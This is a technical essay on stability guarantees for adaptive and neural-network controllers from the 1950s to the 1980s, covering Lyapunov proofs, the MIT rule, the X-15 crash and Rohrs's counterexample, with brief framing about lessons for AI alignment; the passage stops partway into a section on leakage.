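# Stability guarantees for learned controllers: the neurocontrol research of the 1990s and its lessons for AI alignment

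## What a stability guarantee for a learning controller says

Neurocontrol is the use of neural networks to control physical systems such as robot arms, aircraft and chemical reactors. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Engineers have built such controllers since the late 1980s, and some tried to prove that the controlled system would stay under control while the network was still learning. They built on adaptive control, the study of controllers that change their own parameters from measurements while they run. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace adaptive control to the 1950s, when autopilot designers wanted controllers that could retune themselves as a fast aircraft moved between flight conditions.

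Calling a learning controller "proved stable" can mean several different things, some of them much weaker than the phrase suggests.

### Plant, loop and stability

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. Its state, x, is the set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict what the plant will do under a given input. For a cart on a rail, these are its position and speed. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into an input u, such as a force or a valve setting. When connected, the plant and controller form the closed loop, in which each affects what the other does next.

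Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek write in *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, one of the first textbooks on neurocontrol, that the purpose of feedback is to change the behaviour of a system fundamentally. That change can be for the worse. If someone in a shower with long pipes turns the tap further towards hot the colder the water feels, they will soon be scalded, then chilled, then scalded again. Each turn of the tap is a sensible response to the temperature at that moment, but the feedback loop makes the temperature swing because the water takes time to travel through the pipes.

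An equilibrium is a state that the loop does not leave once it gets there. It is stable if the state will stay as close to it as one likes, provided it starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it. Lewis and colleagues regard asymptotic stability as extremely hard to get in practice, because unknown disturbances keep moving the plant's state. In their book, they mostly aim for ultimate boundedness, which means that from every start in a stated region, the state comes within some distance B of the equilibrium after a finite time and stays within it. Starting closer does not make B smaller. An ultimate bound can therefore be valid but too large to be useful, as with a theorem that an aircraft will end up within ten kilometres of its flight path and remain there.

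Engineers can seldom solve the equations of a nonlinear loop, so they look for a Lyapunov function, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, the Russian mathematician who founded this part of stability theory in the 1890s. It is an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never rises along any trajectory. For example, friction drains the energy of a pendulum released from rest, so we know it cannot swing higher than it started, even without a formula for its motion. If V never rises, the equilibrium is stable, but proving that trajectories converge to it takes a further argument. When V strictly decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, which means that nearby trajectories also converge to it.

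### Three guarantees under one name

With a pendulum it is obvious what the proof is about. With a learning controller it isn't.

One can freeze the controller by fixing its weights at their current values, then ask whether the resulting loop is stable. A guarantee of this kind holds only for those weights.

One can instead ask whether the loop stays stable while the controller learns. The weights then change along with the plant's state, so both are part of the state of a larger system, and V has to depend on both. Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *Adaptive Control* course point out that this larger system is nonlinear even when the plant is linear, since the controller multiplies a changing parameter by a changing measurement. One hopes to prove that every signal stays bounded and that the control error goes to zero, or at least becomes small.

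One can also ask whether the learned parameters approach the true values for the plant. Annaswamy and Fradkov reserve the word "learning" for this. Learning in this sense requires persistent excitation, meaning that the signals in the loop vary enough to identify the unknown parameters. They stress that a controller can track well while its parameters are wrong, and they count this as a strength because the controller can then behave safely before the learning finishes.

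These guarantees can fail when a plant has two or more state variables. A controller can drive the state to infinity by switching between settings at the wrong moments, even if each setting is stable when held fixed.

### Accurate on the data, unstable in the loop

Error on recorded data, the usual measure of a neural network, is a poor guide to whether a controller is stable. For example, the plant dx/dt = x + u is unstable without control, because any deviation from zero grows exponentially. An expert controls it with u = −2x, which turns the loop into dx/dt = −x, so the state decays to zero. Suppose all the recordings come from calm operation, with x never further than 0.01 from zero. A network that always outputs zero is then wrong by at most 0.02. That error looks small, but with this network in the loop, any deviation grows 148-fold in five units of time. The state soon leaves the recorded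 range, and the recordings don't show what a trained network would do there (the proofs of the 1990s had to assume a bounded "approximation region" for this reason). Stability depends on how steeply the controller responds to a deviation, which an average error over tiny deviations barely reflects.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner that imitates an expert well on recorded data can still destabilise the plant, even when the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert. Their argument uses two possible plants, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other, and there are too few recordings to tell which pair produced them. Doing nothing would be safe on both plants, but it would be a bad imitation. Any controller that imitates well on the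 recorded states destabilises one of the two plants. Its error in operation is then larger than its error on the data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The theorem covers every algorithm that learns from recordings alone, if the learned controller is a smooth function of the current state, with at most some added noise that does not depend on the state. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show that most imitators fail. Plain imitation works if the expert's data spread widely enough over the possible trajectories. Controllers that commit to several actions at a time, or that choose at random in a way that depends on the state, can also avoid the failure. In a simulation on a plant built to be hard, ordinary imitation failed badly and these richer controllers did better. Over time, though, zero input and pure random noise outperformed every learned controller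 in the test. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast this with discrete choices, such as the next word in a sentence, where errors grow at most polynomially according to earlier theory.

Lewis and colleagues had made the general point about neurocontrol decades earlier. Even a network with no memory becomes part of a dynamical system once it sits in a loop, and it behaves in ways it did not outside the loop. They complained that early neurocontrol papers ignored this and offered simulations that looked good.

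### One learning controller in full

The plant is now dx/dt = ax + u, where a = 1 but the designer does not know it. The controller is u = −kx, and it learns its gain k by the rule

dk/dt = g x²,

where g is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. As long as x is away from zero the gain rises, and eventually it is high enough to pull x back. Ilchmann and Ryan (2006), in *Adaptive and non-adaptive control without identification*, survey the large family of controllers that grew out of this rule, which several researchers arrived at almost simultaneously in the 1980s.

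With a frozen gain the loop is dx/dt = (1 − k)x, which is stable exactly when k is greater than 1. With a learning gain, try

V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/(2g).

The first term measures how far the plant is from its target, and the second how far the gain is from 2, the gain that would give dx/dt = −x. Along any trajectory the first term changes at the rate x·dx/dt = (1 − k)x². The second changes at the rate (k − 2)/g times g x², which is (k − 2)x². Add them and k cancels:

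dV/dt = (1 − k)x² + (k − 2)x² = −x².

So V falls at rate x², whatever the gain is. The learning rule was chosen to produce this cancellation. The designer doesn't need to know a, because the controller doesn't use the number 2, which is a + 1; only the proof does.

Proving convergence takes one more step, because V stops falling whenever x = 0, even if k is far from 2. V cannot go below zero and it loses x² per unit of time, so the total area under the curve of x² is at most the starting value of V. V also keeps x and k bounded, so x² cannot change arbitrarily fast. Since the curve of x² has finite area and limited slope, x² must go to zero, and so must x. The gain k never decreases and is bounded, so it settles at some finite value. Ilchmann and Ryan (2003), in *On Gain Adaptation in Adaptive Control*, give the same two conclusions for a class of linear plants with many inputs and outputs,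 namely that the state goes to zero and the gain goes to a finite limit.

This example is simple enough to go further than the proof. The quantity x² + (k − 1)²/g stays constant along every trajectory, as one can check by differentiating it. The state therefore peaks when k passes 1, and the final gain follows from setting x = 0. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0:

| Learning speed g | V at the start | Highest x | Time of the peak | Final k |
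|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 | 1.005 | 0.01 | 11.05 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.41 | 0.62 | 2.41 |
| 0.01 | 200.5 | 10.05 | 2.98 | 2.005 |

With g = 1, the final gain is 2.41 when x starts at 1 and 4.16 when x starts at 3, so the plant alone does not determine the final gain. Mareels, Van Gils and colleagues (1999), in *Asymptotic Dynamics in Adaptive Gain Control*, note that the limit depends on the initial condition in general. If the controller is written as u = −(1 + estimate of a)x, as in the Illinois course, the two runs end with estimates of 1.41 and 3.16 for a parameter whose true value is 1. According to further notes from the University of Illinois, "estimate" is a misleading word here, since the rule only searches through gains until it finds one that works. Once x has died out, the controller has nothing left to learn from, so the error in the estimate is permanent.

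Stability during learning also doesn't mean the controller is safe to freeze. If g = 0.01 and learning stops at time 2, the gain stays at about 0.24, and x grows from about 6.6 without limit, doubling roughly every 0.9 units of time. The theorem covers the loop only while learning continues, so it doesn't apply to the controller frozen at time 2.

The proof also allows x to grow large before it shrinks. With g = 0.01 the proof still holds and V falls at rate x² throughout, but x rises to ten times its starting value before it comes down. If x is an aircraft's pitch error in degrees, an error of one degree grows to ten. This can happen because V is the sum of two terms, one for the plant's deviation and one for the error in the gain. At the start V is 200.5, with 0.5 from the plant's deviation and 200 from the gain error. At the peak the gain term has fallen to 50 and the plant term has risen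 to 50.5, so V has halved even though the plant is in a much worse state.

V does bound x, but with g = 0.01 the bound is about 20, and calculating it requires a, which the designer does not know. If a were 10, x would peak at about 100. A designer who knew an upper limit on a in advance could turn this bound into a real guarantee, but the theorem assumes no such limit, so it gives no useful information about the transient, the period before the loop settles. Ilchmann and Ryan list this among the rule's shortcomings, along with its sensitivity to measurement noise, which can make the gain grow without limit (a case of parameter drift).

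Fast learning, with g = 100, almost removes the peak, but it leaves a gain of 11 where anything above 1 would have been enough, and high gains amplify sensor noise. In their survey, Ilchmann and Ryan describe an alternative called funnel control. The designer sets in advance a boundary that the error must not cross, and the controller raises its gain steeply as the error nears the boundary and lowers it again afterwards. For the plants it covers, this guarantees a bound on the transient error. But the gain depends only on the present error and the current time, so the controller accumulates nothing from experience, and Ilchmann and Ryan class the method as non-adaptive.

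Everything so far also assumes that the designer knows which way the input pushes. Suppose someone wires the actuator backwards, so that the plant becomes dx/dt = x − u, but keeps the learning rule from the proof. As x grows, the controller raises its gain, which makes x grow faster. From x = 1 and k = 0 with g = 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, even as they learn and meet situations unlike their training. The history of neurocontrol is relevant because it shows what engineers' proofs that a learning system would behave as intended did not cover. The question for alignment is how much of what they learned about these gaps applies to systems whose goal nobody can write down as x = 0.

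## 1958 to 1980: tuning by gradient, tuning by proof, and the X-15 crash

The rule dk/dt = g x² came out of a proof. The first popular rule for a learning controller did not. Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published it in 1958, and engineers came to call it the MIT rule. The designer first writes down a reference model, a small simulation of how an ideal plant would respond to the same command. The tracking error e is the plant's output minus the model's. The controller then moves its adjustable parameter θ in the direction that reduces e² fastest:

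dθ/dt = −g e ∂e/∂θ

Here g is again the speed of learning, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error would change per unit change in θ. The rule is gradient descent on squared error. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that pattern recognition researchers, including Bernard Widrow, used a similar rule in the early 1960s, and that Widrow's filters helped lay the foundation for neural networks.

### How the MIT rule goes unstable

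One example is a mass on a spring with a damper, where the mass, stiffness and damping all equal one. The plant is then d²y/dt² + dy/dt + y = u, or 1/(s² + s + 1) as a transfer function. The controller multiplies the command r by θ, so u = θr, and the reference model is the same plant with θ = 1, which makes 1 the correct value of θ. The plant is stable on its own, and with θ fixed the controller doesn't react to the output, so the system is stable for every fixed θ and any instability must come from the learning.

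Now hold the command at a constant R and let the model settle there. A unit change in θ shifts the settled output by R, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −gRe. If the plant responded instantly, e would equal (θ − 1)R, θ would approach 1 at the rate gR², and faster learning would always be better. But the mass takes time to move. The error really obeys

d²e/dt² + de/dt + e = (θ − 1)R,

and differentiating once more and putting in the learning rule gives

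d³e/dt³ + d²e/dt² + de/dt + gR²e = 0.

Edward Routh's nineteenth-century stability test shows that the solutions of this equation die out exactly when gR² is below 1. With g = 0.5 and a command of 1, the error oscillates with a period of about 7.3 time units and shrinks to roughly 28% of its size with each cycle. If the command is 2 instead, each cycle is about two and a half times as large as the one before.

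The command appears squared because it acts through both the plant and the learning rule. In a fixed linear controller, doubling the command only doubles the response. An engineer who tested the learning loop with commands of 1 would have seen it behave well, but the test would not have shown how it would respond to a command of 2.

Delay causes the instability. At the boundary, where gR² = 1, the loop oscillates at one radian per time unit. At that frequency the plant's output lags its input by a quarter of a cycle, and the learning rule adds another quarter because it accumulates error over time. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late and pushes the wrong way. The control theorist Brian Anderson described this in 2005 as learning and plant dynamics colliding on the same time scale. Slower learning separates the two time scales. With g = 0.01, the loop tolerates any constant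 command below 10. Dividing the update by 1 + R² also works for constant commands, provided g is at most 1. But both remedies require the designer to know roughly how slow the plant is, and adaptive control was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

### Reading the rule off the proof

Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, called the MIT rule popular but heuristic and noted that even quite simple systems could go unstable under it for certain inputs. Parks proposed that the designer instead choose the Lyapunov function first, differentiate it, and pick whatever learning rule removes the term of unknown sign. Lindorff and Carroll, in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*, name Rang, and Shackcloth and Butchart, along with Parks, as the first to use this method to find adaptive laws with guaranteed global stability.

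The method rescues the mass on the spring. Write v for de/dt, and try

V = ¾e² + ½ev + ½v² + (θ − 1)²/(2g).

The first three terms together are positive unless e and v are both zero. Differentiating V along the loop's trajectories gives

dV/dt = −½(e² + v²) + (θ − 1)[r(v + ½e) + (1/g) dθ/dt].

The designer can't know the sign of θ − 1 in a real problem, but can choose dθ/dt. Setting dθ/dt = −g r(v + ½e) makes the bracket zero. V then never rises, for any command and any g, including the command of 2 at which the MIT rule failed. The new rule differs from the old one mainly by the term v, the rate of change of the error, which runs ahead of the error and so makes up for some of the plant's lag.

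With that term, the controller must also measure v, and computing v from a noisy position sensor amplifies the noise. When the controller could measure only the output, Parks's approach was limited to plants with less lag than this one. Theorists needed until about 1980 to prove stability for linear plants of any stated order with only the input and output measured. Their theorems guaranteed that every signal stayed bounded and that the tracking error went to zero, under four assumptions about the plant.

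The designer had to know the sign of the plant's gain, meaning which way the input pushes the output. If the spring plant had an unknown gain b, the last term of V would be multiplied by b. The proof would still work if b were positive, but a negative b would let V go below zero and the proof would fail. The backwards actuator in the earlier example has a negative gain.

The designer also had to know the relative degree, which is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. For a force acting on a mass, it is two if the sensor reads position and one if it reads velocity. No controller can make the plant respond faster than this built-in delay allows, so the reference model must not respond faster either.

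The third assumption was an upper bound on the plant's order, the number of its state variables. The bound determines how many parameters the controller has to adjust. This assumption is the least realistic of the four, because real structures bend in many ways at once and real actuators have their own dynamics, so a model of convenient size always omits some of the dynamics. Rohrs and colleagues built their 1982 counterexample on this omission.

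Last, the plant's zeros had to be stable. A zero is a growth rate at which an input has no effect on the output. The plant d²y/dt² + 2dy/dt + y = du/dt − u has an unstable zero because the input u = eᵗ makes the right-hand side vanish, so the output can stay at zero while the input grows without limit. A controller designed only to minimize tracking error may settle on such an input and track perfectly until the actuator fails.

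The basic theorems also assumed that the unknown parameters were constant, that nothing disturbed the plant, and that the actuator delivered whatever the controller commanded.

### The MH-96 and the flight of 15 November 1967

While theorists worked on these proofs, NASA and the US Air Force were flying an adaptive controller that had no such proof. The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried aloft and released. Between 1959 and 1968 it made 199 flights and reached Mach 6.7 and 354,200 feet. Its control surfaces had almost no effect near its maximum altitude and a very strong effect in dense air, so no single gain suited the whole flight. In two of the three aircraft, the pilot could select the gains. The third, the X-15-3, used the adaptive controller, Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96.

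The MH-96 used a different method from Whitaker's and Parks's. Its principle, as Thompson and Welsh (1970) describe it in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, was to keep the gain as high as possible at all times. A filter picked out the frequency at which the control loop would begin to oscillate. A "gain changer" lowered the gain when oscillation at that frequency exceeded a set level and raised it otherwise. The high gain made the aircraft closely follow a model of the desired response, and the designers needed neither air-speed measurements nor accurate aerodynamic data.

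The X-15's adaptive control system worked well for most of its life. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports only two lasting failures that affected performance in 65 flights. In the simulator, the system kept handling acceptable even when the aerodynamics were altered so much that a pilot could not fly the aircraft unaided. In the report, a pilot calls the aircraft "vastly superior" to the fixed-gain X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

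The same report also describes the system's weaknesses. The older fixed-gain system had already made the horizontal tail surfaces resonate in flight, and the MH-96 had much higher gains. Its engineers therefore added a deep notch filter, which blocks signals near the structure's own frequency. The filter delayed the signals it let through, and the delay produced limit cycles, which are oscillations that sustain themselves at a steady size. The engineers found an acceptable compromise only after they lowered the whole range of gains. The actuators also could move the tail surfaces no faster than 26 degrees per second. Because these surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a large enough demand in pitch left none of that speed for roll. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason, when the pitch gain was far higher than the flight condition required.

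Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft for almost three minutes. The noise reached the gain changer and repeatedly drove the gains down.

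The low gain would have mattered little inside the atmosphere, according to Thompson and Welsh, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that steered the X-15 above the atmosphere. Because a high gain normally meant thin air, the system switched the rockets on automatically when the gain rose above 90% of its maximum and off when it fell below 60%. Noise held the gain down, so the automatic rockets stayed off for most of the time that Adams needed them, and nothing in the cockpit showed that they were off.

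Ground controllers had seen the telemetry go bad and heard Adams report warning lights, yet they kept assuring him that he looked good. About three minutes into the flight, he took manual control of the rockets. His main attitude instrument was in a seldom-used mode, and he apparently misread it and turned the nose further off course. By 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at about Mach 5.

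The X-15 came out of the spin near 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. By then the gains had risen to their maximum. Adams's large control inputs and the fast rotation had saturated the electronics and hidden the small oscillation that the gain changer depended on. The gain needed to come down because air density was rising quickly, but it didn't. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle every 1.5 seconds. A surface moving at its rate limit keeps moving in the old direction after the command has reversed, so each correction came late and helped sustain the oscillation. Adams had no effective control in pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and he was killed.

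### The dispute over the cause

Adaptive control theorists have used the crash to show what happens without a stability proof. Dydek's *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007) cites it as a disastrous consequence of controllers with "unproven stability properties". In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a replica of the MH-96, which failed. They then replaced it with an adaptive controller derived from a Lyapunov argument, which completed the flight under the same fault almost as well as if there had been no fault. They concluded that with modern controllers the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely "without a single exception". An expanded version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), won the outstanding paper award of the IEEE Control Systems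 Society's magazine.

The simulation by Dydek and colleagues is carefully engineered, but they assumed that the electrical disturbance made the right tail surface 80% less effective from 80 seconds into the run until the end. The accounts based on flight data describe noise that lowered the gains, disabled the steering rockets and stopped before Adams reported the spin. They do not describe a one-sided loss of tail effectiveness. The simulated aircraft has no steering rockets, and Dydek and colleagues list position limits for its actuators but no rate limit. They say they had to reconstruct events from the radio transcript because no recorded flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the pitch gain and the servo position in 1970. Their simulated aircraft does drift off course, spin and show a limit cycle, much as the real one did. The assumed fault is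 therefore enough to cause a similar crash, but the simulation does not show that it caused this one.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the proof contributed, because Dydek and colleagues gave the replacement more measurements than the MH-96 had, explicit handling of actuator position limits, and a well-tuned conventional controller underneath, with gains prepared for ten points along the planned trajectory. They credit all of these for its success. The stability analysis also linearises the aircraft's motion around the planned trajectory, and an aircraft flying sideways at Mach 5 is far from that trajectory.

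NASA engineers re-examined the accident to learn what it implied for new vehicles. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies it as the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues, who took part in that review, trace the accident first to management, which did not require tests of the experiment's motor at high altitude, and then to an aircraft design and a ground crew that failed to warn the pilot. They list the MH-96 as a contributing factor because of its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain. They think Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by disengaging the system when he took manual control, as the procedure required.

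In 2017 Jeb Orr, the technical lead of the review, went further and concluded that adaptation was not a cause. Orr blamed the structural filters in combination with actuator rate saturation. Barshi and colleagues, with Orr contributing, attribute the destruction of the aircraft to oscillations that the MH-96 induced. The two accounts are compatible because the MH-96 adaptive system included filters and servos as well as a gain changer. With that much delay, that much gain and those actuators, the loop would have oscillated even if the gain had been constant.

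Still, the gain was at its maximum in thickening air because the gain changer had raised it and then failed to lower it. Thompson and Welsh had already written in 1970 that the adaptive concept was not solely to blame for the loss, and that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the instability. But they added that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", since in theory it was supposed to work regardless of such practical compromises. Their verdict seems the fairest. Both later readings also suit the people who made them. Dydek and colleagues design provably stable adaptive controllers. Orr is a flight control specialist for NASA's Space Launch System, according to ACGSC, a committee of aerospace control engineers, and NASA (2015) acknowledges that the system's adaptive controller borrows ideas from the X-15's.

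The crash is therefore a poor example of the harm a missing proof can do. A theorem of the 1980 kind would have assumed a plant of known maximum order and actuators that could keep up with their commands. The final oscillation came from actuators that could not keep up and from the filter that the bending structure had made necessary. Even the 2010 replacement handles limits on how far a control surface can move, whereas the limit in the crash was on how fast it could move. The accident is much better evidence about the design of the system around a learning rule. The controller's designers let a tuned parameter stand in for air density, the signal it learned from disappeared when the pilot moved the stick hard, and the pilot had no indication of either.

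Pilots rated the fixed-gain X-15s about as highly as the adaptive one in most phases of flight, and the fixed-gain aircraft flew satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. Thompson and Welsh therefore advised designers to make sure, before choosing an adaptive system, that it offers distinct advantages over a well-designed simpler one.

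## The 1980s: proved adaptive controllers that failed, and their repairs

The theorems of 1980 do not cover plants with fast dynamics that the designer's model leaves out. *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982), an MIT doctoral thesis, examines how the proved algorithms behave on such plants. It covers four classes of algorithm in continuous time and three in discrete time, and calls the practical consequences disastrous.

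### Rohrs's counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, gave the example that control engineers still use. The designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1). The real plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor is a heavily damped response that dies out in a fraction of a second, and for slow signals it equals one. The controller is u = k_r r − ky, where r is the command and y the measured output, and it is meant to make the plant behave like the reference model 3/(s + 3). On the plant the designer assumes, k = 1 and k_r = 1.5 would do this exactly. The learning rules are dk/dt = ey and dk_r/dt = −er, where e is again the tracking error. The Lyapunov proof is valid for the assumed plant.

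The real plant delays a sinusoid by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, at √259 ≈ 16.1 radians per second. It also shrinks the sinusoid to about 1/17 of its size. If k is above 17, a disturbance at that frequency therefore comes back around the loop larger than it left, and the loop is unstable. A gain of 1 is far below this limit, so the extra dynamics do no harm unless something drives k upward. Rohrs and colleagues started at k = 0.65 and tried these inputs:

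| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Length of run (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | 20 | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | 20 | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 | output settles, k drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | 1,120 | output settles, k drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the error and the output contain the same sinusoid, so their product has a constant part. The learning rule integrates this constant into a steadily growing gain, which then multiplies the same sinusoid as it is fed back to the plant. The half-cycle delay also makes the correction reinforce the error. With the command at that frequency, the loop failed while its parameters were still well inside the range in which a controller with fixed parameters would have been stable.

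The other mechanism, parameter drift, works at any frequency, including zero. The constant-disturbance run shows it most simply. With r = 0 the reference model's output is also zero, so e equals y and the rule becomes dk/dt = y², which has the same form as dk/dt = g x² in the scalar example. Feedback shrinks the constant disturbance d to d/(1 + 2k) but never removes it, so the gain keeps rising and reaches 17 after about 800 seconds. The time to failure scales as 1/d², so a smaller disturbance only postpones the failure.

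How long a smaller disturbance delays instability matters a good deal. The 1982 conference version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues), reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotovic found errors in those simulations, and Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues thanked them in a 1983 preprint that gave the corrected sizes, 0.5 and 3. By the inverse-square law, the constant disturbance of 3 millionths in the 1982 paper would have taken some 25 million years to cause instability. The correction left the qualitative claim intact but dispelled the impression that any trace of noise would wreck an adaptive controller within seconds.

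Rohrs and colleagues also softened their conclusions. In 1982 they wrote that the algorithms could not be "considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods of control". By 1985 they accepted the algorithms where "safety nets" could guarantee stability, such as a switch to a backup controller already known to be stable.

### Two replies

The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, directly after the 1985 paper. Åström accepted the simulations and thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment", but thought the explanation was incomplete. A constant command carries enough information to determine only one parameter, and this controller adjusts two. Every pair on the line k_r = k + 0.5 gives the right steady output, so the data give no reason to prefer k = 1 to k = 16. A disturbance can therefore push the parameters along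 the line until k passes 17, while the output still looks correct. Åström applied the rule of thumb "don't fit a model to bad data". He recommended using a command that varies slowly and strongly enough, and otherwise adding a test signal or switching the learning off.

Brian Anderson, looking back in 2005, objected that the conditions in the stability theorems were sufficient but not necessary, so a controller can remain stable on a plant that violates them.

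The objection is correct, and it counts against the 1982 paper's statement that instability would set in "with a high probability". It doesn't affect the simulations, which show failure directly. Engineers at the time had adaptive controllers that worked, and *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985) helped to explain why. It showed that an adaptive controller can be robust if it samples the plant slowly compared with the dynamics its model omits, as many successful applications did.

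### Persistent excitation

Åström's argument depends on persistent excitation, which has an exact definition. Let w(t) be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here r and y. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a time T and a number α > 0 such that, for every t,

∫ w(τ)w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, with τ running from t to t + T.

I is the identity matrix. The condition requires that an error in any fixed combination of the parameters be detectable from the signals within every time interval of length T. With a constant command, r and y settle to constants. Moving k and k_r together along the line then produces no error, so the condition fails.

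A constant input is enough to determine one parameter, and a sinusoid is enough for two, because the plant's response to it has both a size and a delay. A linear plant with n unknown parameters therefore needs an input with about n/2 different frequencies, and one sinusoid is enough for Rohrs's controller.

Rohrs and colleagues pointed out that counting the frequencies in the input is not enough. Their sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second passes the usual test for two parameters, yet it is one of the inputs that destabilized the loop. The excitation must also be at frequencies where the model is accurate. Åström's *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) also gives excitation the major role in these failures.

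Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, turned this into a sharp test for slow learning. The mass on a spring from the MIT rule example, again with u = θr, shows how it works. The rule is now dθ/dt = −ger. If the command is R sin ωt and θ changes slowly, the error is (θ − 1) times the plant's delayed response. The average of error times command is then

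½(θ − 1)R² × (1 − ω²)/((1 − ω²)² + ω²).

For ω below 1, this has the same sign as θ − 1, and θ converges. For ω above 1, the response lags the command by more than a quarter of a cycle, the sign reverses, and θ moves away from 1. This happens for every positive g, however small, even though the command is persistently exciting. When the command contains many frequencies, the "good" ones must outweigh the "bad" ones for θ to converge, with each weighted by how strongly the plant responds to it. Filtering the signals before they reach the learning rule can make the good frequencies outweigh the bad ones, but the designer needs to know roughly where the bad frequencies begin.

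Excitation must also be strong relative to the disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a 1986 result by Narendra and Annaswamy that every signal stays bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. To provide that excitation, an operator has to shake the plant on purpose. But in many plants the purpose of control is to hold things still, so good control removes the information that learning needs.

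### Bursting

A loop that lacks excitation can behave well for a long time, oscillate violently, recover, and later repeat the cycle. Engineers call this bursting, and Anderson analysed it in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985).

Annaswamy and Fradkov give a small example. The plant moves in steps, y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t), the target is y = 1, and the controller is u = −θ₁y + θ₂. The loop is then

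y(t+1) = (a − bθ₁)y(t) + bθ₂.

As in Rohrs's case, a line of pairs (θ₁, θ₂) holds y at 1. Each step multiplies any deviation from 1 by m = a − bθ₁, which varies along the line. While y stays at 1, the data don't depend on m, so small disturbances can move the parameters along the line without a visible change in the data. Once m falls below −1, deviations alternate in sign and grow. At m = −1.1, a deviation of 0.01 becomes 1 in about 48 steps.

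But the oscillation also excites the loop, which gives the learning rule the information it needs to find better parameters quickly, and y returns to 1. Without the excitation, the drift begins again. An operator who watches only the output has no warning of the next burst, because the output stays good until the burst starts.

### Thirty-two hours of good behaviour

The scalar loop from the Lyapunov proof, dx/dt = x + u with u = −kx and dk/dt = x², shows how long drift can stay hidden. In this example, the right-hand side of the plant equation also includes a constant disturbance d = 0.1, and the actuator has two lags of 0.1 seconds each that the designer left out of the model.

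With k fixed, the characteristic equation, whose roots determine stability, is

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0.

Routh's test gives stability for k between 1 and 16.2. The original proof, which ignores the lags, gives no upper limit.

The state settles at x = d/(k − 1), so the gain rises at the rate d²/(k − 1)². Integrating this rate shows that k − 1 grows roughly as (3d²t)^(1/3).

| Time | k | x | Factor by which k could still rise |
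|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.8 | 0.021 | 2.8 |
| 10 hours | 11.3 | 0.010 | 1.4 |
| 24 hours | 14.7 | 0.007 | 1.1 |
| 32.5 hours | 16.2 | 0.0066 | 1.0 |

The error, which is the usual measure of performance, falls by two thirds between the first hour and the end of the first day, so a day-long acceptance test would have ended with the best figures so far. The quantity in the last column, which can't be seen in the output, gets worse the whole time. After about 32 hours the loop begins to oscillate with a period of 0.7 seconds. The oscillation raises x², which makes k rise faster, and because this rule never lowers k, the loop cannot recover. Halving the disturbance would delay the oscillation to about 130 hours.

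Annaswamy and Fradkov compare drift to the wind-up of an ordinary integral controller, which keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove. Most of the 1980s repairs were ways to stop this accumulation.

### Leakage and its price

The simplest repair lets the gain leak away:

dk/dt = x² − 0.001k.

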